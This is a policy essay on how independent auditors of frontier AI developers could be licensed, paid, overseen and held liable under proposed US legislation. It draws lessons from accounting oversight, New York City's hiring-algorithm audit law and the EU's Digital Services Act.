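The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs). The idea goes back to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete to find the best methods. They thought this would avoid both slow, detailed government rules and industry self-regulation.

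Fathom has promoted its own version. In a statement on Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and leaving them unchanged won't work. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". A verifier would lose its licence if its tests went out of date, whereas a legislature might take years to replace an outdated rule.

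The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks competition would have the opposite effect. Because developers choose and pay the verifier, he expects verifiers to compete to be fast and cheap and to check only the minimum that the government demands. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which also had government recognition. He also doubts that punishment would deter them, since the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. In Fathom's version, as Scholl describes it, developers join voluntarily in return for partial protection from liability, and a verifier's only sanction is to refuse certification, which may lose it the client.

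Some of this doesn't apply to the FRONTIER Act. The July version requires the largest developers to use a verifier, and Trahan's summary lists no protection from liability in return. That version also gives verifiers a reason to record their doubts. The regulator must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make.

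How well that works depends on how often anyone discovers a bad assessment. In a hypothetical case, leniency wins a verifier a client worth $3 million a year, but the verifier would lose a licence worth $50 million if caught. If only a disaster would expose the leniency, and there is a 1% chance of one each year, the expected loss is $500,000 a year, less than the $3 million gain. Scholl is then right, and honest firms will lose business to lenient ones. If officials instead repeat one assessment in ten and always spot a lenient one, the expected loss rises to at least $5 million a year and leniency no longer pays.

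A regulator could also assign verifiers at random. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. Verifiers would stop competing for clients, but they could still compete on accuracy. The pollution auditors in Gujarat could not choose their clients, but they earned more when repeat measurements confirmed their readings. A regulator could similarly give more assignments to verifiers whose findings are later confirmed, although accuracy would be harder to define for red-team findings than for pollution readings. The July bill, however, leaves the developer to hire its own verifier.

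The alternative is for the government to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, this might be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. But a government review can constrain developers only to the extent that the agency has enough staff to keep up with every release. Governments can also keep their review standards secret, which prevents outsiders from judging how demanding those standards are. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration planned to share its scheme for vetting new models only with selected companies.

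### Who would audit the auditors

Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN tells Fathom that people will always suspect bias when a company pays for its own audit, so another body has to make sure the auditors follow the rules. Other industries use accreditation for this. Before an audit firm starts work, an accreditor examines whether it has competent staff, sound methods and rules on conflicts of interest. The accreditor then visits the firm from time to time.

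Accreditation would help customers avoid outright impostors, but it wouldn't reveal much about whether a competent firm went easy on a particular developer. To find that out, someone has to review the records of that audit. In American accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, does this. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for their work, and inspects selected audits to check whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year.

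In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found that in about 46% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many risky audits, so the share for all audits is presumably lower. Even so, the rate is high for a profession with a century of practice, detailed standards and an inspector that can close a firm down.

An equivalent body for AI could read the transcripts behind a verifier's conclusion, rerun some of the automated tests and check whether the red team attacked the released version. The FRONTIER Act would have an under secretary of commerce license and oversee verifiers, and would require Congress's Government Accountability Office to report every year on how independent the verifiers are. The under secretary would need staff who understand misuse testing well enough to catch a bad verifier, but such people are scarce, and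 verifiers and developers want to hire them too. With only about five companies to assess, it may not make sense to split these experts between auditing developers and checking the auditors.

Nobody has settled what an auditing firm owes if its audit is wrong. Fathom warns that open-ended liability discourages firms from entering the field, and Brown wants specialist insurance for them. Auditors should arguably pay for careless work, but a firm that earns $1 million from an audit could never cover the damage from a billion-dollar attack. Compulsory insurance would give victims somewhat more to claim, and would give insurers their own reasons to ask how firms carry out their tests. A legal cap on damages for auditors who followed a recognised standard might also bring in more firms, provided the standard was good.

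### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has already tried compulsory audits on simpler algorithms. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use software to screen candidates to have it independently audited for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their software does this. If they decide it doesn't, they publish nothing, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without published documents is exempt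 or evading the law.

The city could have investigated, but it relied largely on complaints, and rejected candidates seldom know what software the employer used. City officials examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the state comptroller reviewed the city's work in 2025, the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32 companies. Fines start at no more than $500, so an employer might sensibly risk a fine rather than pay for an audit. Local Law 144 also sets no limit on how biased the software may be. However bad the audit result, employers only have to publish the figures under that law, although ordinary discrimination law still applies to them.

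A law on frontier models could avoid the first problem fairly easily. The FRONTIER Act's coverage depends on computing power, revenue and spending, which are harder to dispute than whether software "substantially" assists a decision, and a regulator can keep track of a handful of developers. The regulator would have to look for violations itself, because waiting for complaints would work even worse for misuse than it did for hiring. The victim of a cyberattack usually can't tell which model the attacker used.

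The EU's Digital Services Act offers a useful model. Very large online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has one month to adopt a written response, which a regulator will read. The response must either set out how the platform will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify its refusal and describe any alternative measures.

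Anyone who commissions a misuse audit can use the contract to require the developer to act on the findings, without waiting for legislation. The developer would have a month after each serious finding to repair the fault or explain in writing why it won't, and a named executive would have to sign the explanation. The auditor could publish it without any details that would help an attacker. A manager who wanted to leave a gap in the biological filter until after a launch would then need an executive to sign the explanation for the delay.
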